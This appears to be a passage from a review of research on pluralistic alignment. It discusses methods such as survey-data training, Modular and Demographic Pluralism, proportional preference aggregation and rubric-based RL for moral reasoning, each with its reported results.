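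The preliminary tests were two training runs with a version of Llama 3 8B. Each run rewarded one end of one value and set a target for another. In one, the reward favoured indulgence over restraint, while the target was an even split between individualism and collectivism. In both runs, the model's default answers concentrated on the rewarded side, and its stances on the other value moved closer to the target, as measured by the AI judge that had also guided the training.

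The tests show that a developer can train a model toward a reward and a target distribution of opinions at the same time, at least in these two cases. They don't show that a model can match the opinions of any real public, because the researchers chose symmetrical targets instead of survey results. Both targets also gave no weight to the middle of the scale. A model that met them would almost never give a balanced reply, so its replies would differ more from one another, but each would include a narrower range of views.

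### Training on survey results

Sorensen and colleagues suggested training models directly on survey data but were unsure whether the benefits would extend to new questions. Jo tested this with OpinionQA and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small tuned model. Jo used the same penalty as pretraining and Spectrum Tuning, applied to the survey's share for each answer letter.

Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen. Choosing the best single temperature for all the questions, with no training, reduced it to 0.17, so roughly half of the improvement could come from adjusting how concentrated the answers were. The rest suggests that the model had learned something about which answers people prefer, because changing the temperature can't change how the model ranks the answers.

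When Jo trained the model on one topic and tested it on another, its answers moved closer to the public's in all but one combination. Training on politics, for instance, brought its answers about trust in institutions noticeably closer.

But the training may not affect the answers ordinary users see. Jo asked the model eight open questions, 100 times each, including what it thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare. Its written replies showed no discernible change after the training. The model had learned to spread its probability over answer letters, which is enough to pass a survey test. It also did worse on most topics in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, perhaps because it had become less certain about answer letters in general.

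Jo's second dataset came from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess how 100 people answered a question, such as what people read besides books. The model had to write its answers, and training reduced the total variation distance on unseen questions by 7 percentage points, to 0.67. This time, training also changed the model's ordinary writing. It gave shorter replies, cut off about one story in three, and told jokes without their punchlines, probably because the short training answers had taught it to stop early. But its jokes were more varied than before.

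### Simulating the groups within a population

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the main model unchanged and adds smaller models that represent different communities. The researchers trained six of these on news and social media from the political left, centre and right. Each community model writes a comment on the question, and the main model produces a separate answer distribution from each comment. The system then averages these distributions, and can weight each community by its share of the population.

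On GlobalOpinionQA, the method reduced ChatGPT's average Jensen-Shannon distance from people's answers from 0.435 to 0.316, and the tuned Llama 2 13B's from 0.322 to 0.286. The improvement was largest for the United States and smallest for Nigeria, as one might expect, since the community models were trained mostly on American text. Adding a model trained on Asian or African cultural material reduced the distance for countries in those regions by a further 5 to 7 percent.

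The paper also reports better results on MoralChoice, a collection of moral dilemmas. But the target for each ambiguous dilemma was an assumed 50/50 split rather than people's actual answers, so the result shows that the method makes models less certain about hard cases, not that it makes them match the public. The researchers warn that hateful communities could use the method to gain representation.

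Six communities give a coarse picture of a country, and each contributes only one distribution. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds smaller groups from public statistics and needs no specially trained models. The method always uses age and gender, and for each question an AI model adds education, religion or ethnicity where relevant. The system forms a group for each plausible combination of these attributes, then writes an imaginary person for each group and several perspectives that people in the group might hold. The main model predicts an answer distribution for each perspective, and the system averages these within each group, then across groups.

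Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on 28,763 combinations of country and question. The table gives average Jensen-Shannon distances from the survey results. For the first column of figures, the prompt only named the country.

| Model | Country named | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism, population weights | Demographic Pluralism, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
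| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

Demographic Pluralism matched the surveys most closely for every model. Much of its advantage comes from allowing for disagreement within groups. Where individual survey records were available, Qwen2.5's distance from the surveys was 0.211 with several perspectives per group and 0.314 with only one.

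In the last two columns, counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by size, which is awkward for a method meant to mirror a population. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so weighting by size gave more influence to the worse predictions. The estimates of group size are also rough, because they treat attributes such as religion and education as independent.

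Alternatively, averaging many perspectives may help mainly by flattening overconfident predictions. The main comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include a uniform distribution. But flattening is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because in a separate analysis with Mistral, the method also came closest on questions where more than 60 percent of people chose the same answer.

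Both methods are better suited to simulating a survey than to answering the brothers' question. They estimate a distribution by running models many times, and someone who wants advice would still get either one answer drawn from it or a list of percentages. Wu and colleagues say their estimates shouldn't replace surveys or consultation with the communities concerned.

### Recovering shares from comparisons

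Developers already collect many pairwise comparisons for preference tuning. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that these comparisons do not, in general, reveal what share of people would choose each view first. Developers therefore can't generally use them in place of a separate survey to make a model match those shares.

Two hypothetical countries are choosing between a ban on assisted dying, a law allowing it only for the terminally ill, and a law allowing it for any adult. In the first country, half of the people want the ban, half want the law for any adult, and everyone ranks the law for the terminally ill second. In the second, all six possible rankings are equally common. In both countries, people split 50/50 between any two options. But nobody in the first country ranks the law for the terminally ill first, while a third of people in the second do. A training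 method that uses only these pairwise comparisons can't distinguish the two countries.

Kim and colleagues instead calculate the most support each view could have. Anyone who ranks a view first must prefer it to every alternative, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest share in any comparison. Their method gives each view a probability in proportion to this limit. Here is what it would do in the earlier example, where the law for the terminally ill was both larger groups' second choice:

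| View | First choice | Upper limit | Share of model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminally ill only | 20% | 55% | 41% |
| Ban | 45% | 45% | 33% |
| Any adult | 35% | 35% | 26% |

Each view gets at least 74 percent of the share it should have, whereas ordinary RLHF at a β of 10 nearly eliminates support for the law for any adult. But the compromise still gets twice its proper share, and ordinary RLHF at a β of 1 gives almost the same result. With only two views, the new method matches first choices exactly.

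Proportional shares also conflict with majority rule. The law for the terminally ill would beat a ban by 55 to 45 and the law for any adult by 65 to 35. If a rule always chose the option that beats each of the others, the model would therefore never express the other two views. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee both proportionality and this kind of majority rule, and they provide a setting that gives up some of one to get more of the other.

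One experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to test the trade-off between giving each film its proper share and choosing films people prefer. At the method's most proportional setting, every film got at least 49 percent of its proper share on average, and people preferred the method's choice to a random film 60 percent of the time. With RLHF, they preferred the choice 78 percent of the time, but at least one film got none of its share. Language models were harder to make proportional. When Qwen2.5 3B learned simulated people's favourite colours with the method, the worst-represented colour got only 9 percent of its proper share, compared with almost none under DPO. Neither experiment involved moral opinions.

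### Training moral reasoning with a rubric

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether moral reasoning requires training that preserves variety. They used *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria written by people. The criteria assess the reasoning in a reply, including which considerations it raises and how it weighs them, rather than the verdict.

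The reward was the weighted share of desirable criteria that a reply met, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones. Using GPT-5 as the judge during training would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained a small model to imitate its grading. This model agreed with GPT-5 on 87 percent of judgements about realistic dilemmas, but on only 69 percent of those where replies had to follow a named ethical theory.

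The researchers compared four algorithms that maximize reward (PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO) with FlowRL, which is designed to produce a range of high-scoring answers. The table shows scores averaged over eight replies to each question.

| Model and task | Before | PPO | GRPO | REINFORCE++ | DAPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, realistic dilemmas | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
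| Llama 3.1 8B, realistic dilemmas | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, named theories | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, named theories | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

DAPO scored highest in every row, so a model can do well on this rubric without a method that preserves variety. But FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO throughout, so it is hard to conclude that maximizing reward is better in general.

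The scores are averages, so they also can't measure any benefit from variety. Eight equally good replies defending different positions would score the same as one of them repeated eight times. FlowRL's target depends only on reward, not on the public's distribution of views, so a model trained with it would seldom express a popular view that scored badly.

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by arguing that good answers to moral questions are more alike than good answers to mathematical ones. They mapped the embeddings of 500 high-scoring replies per question, and in the six examples they show, the moral replies formed tighter clusters. They also looked at six replies, two from each of three training methods, to a dilemma in which a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities for praising a poor dress. All six recommended an honest but constructive review and a private word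 with the brand.

The clusters are better evidence about the rubric than about morality, because replies that meet the same criteria tend to resemble one another even if they reach different verdicts. A rubric rewards replies that mention everyone affected, weigh the options and end with practical advice. Embeddings also don't measure stance well. Rubrics may miss good reasoning too. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) investigates this by having models write criteria for moral dilemmas and comparing these with human philosophers' criteria.

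*Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper that appears to be a later version of the study, draws a more cautious conclusion. Its abstract states that the results "do not imply that diversity is unimportant in alignment" and that the need to preserve variety depends on which answers the evaluator rewards.

The blogger's dilemma may have an answer that most people would accept. A better test would take a question that divides people, such as assisted dying, and have supporters of each view write the best case they can for their side. If the rubric scored these replies equally, training on it would not favour one verdict over another, although a model could still settle on one by chance. If one side consistently scored higher, the researchers would need to find out whether its arguments were better or the people who wrote the criteria had favoured it.
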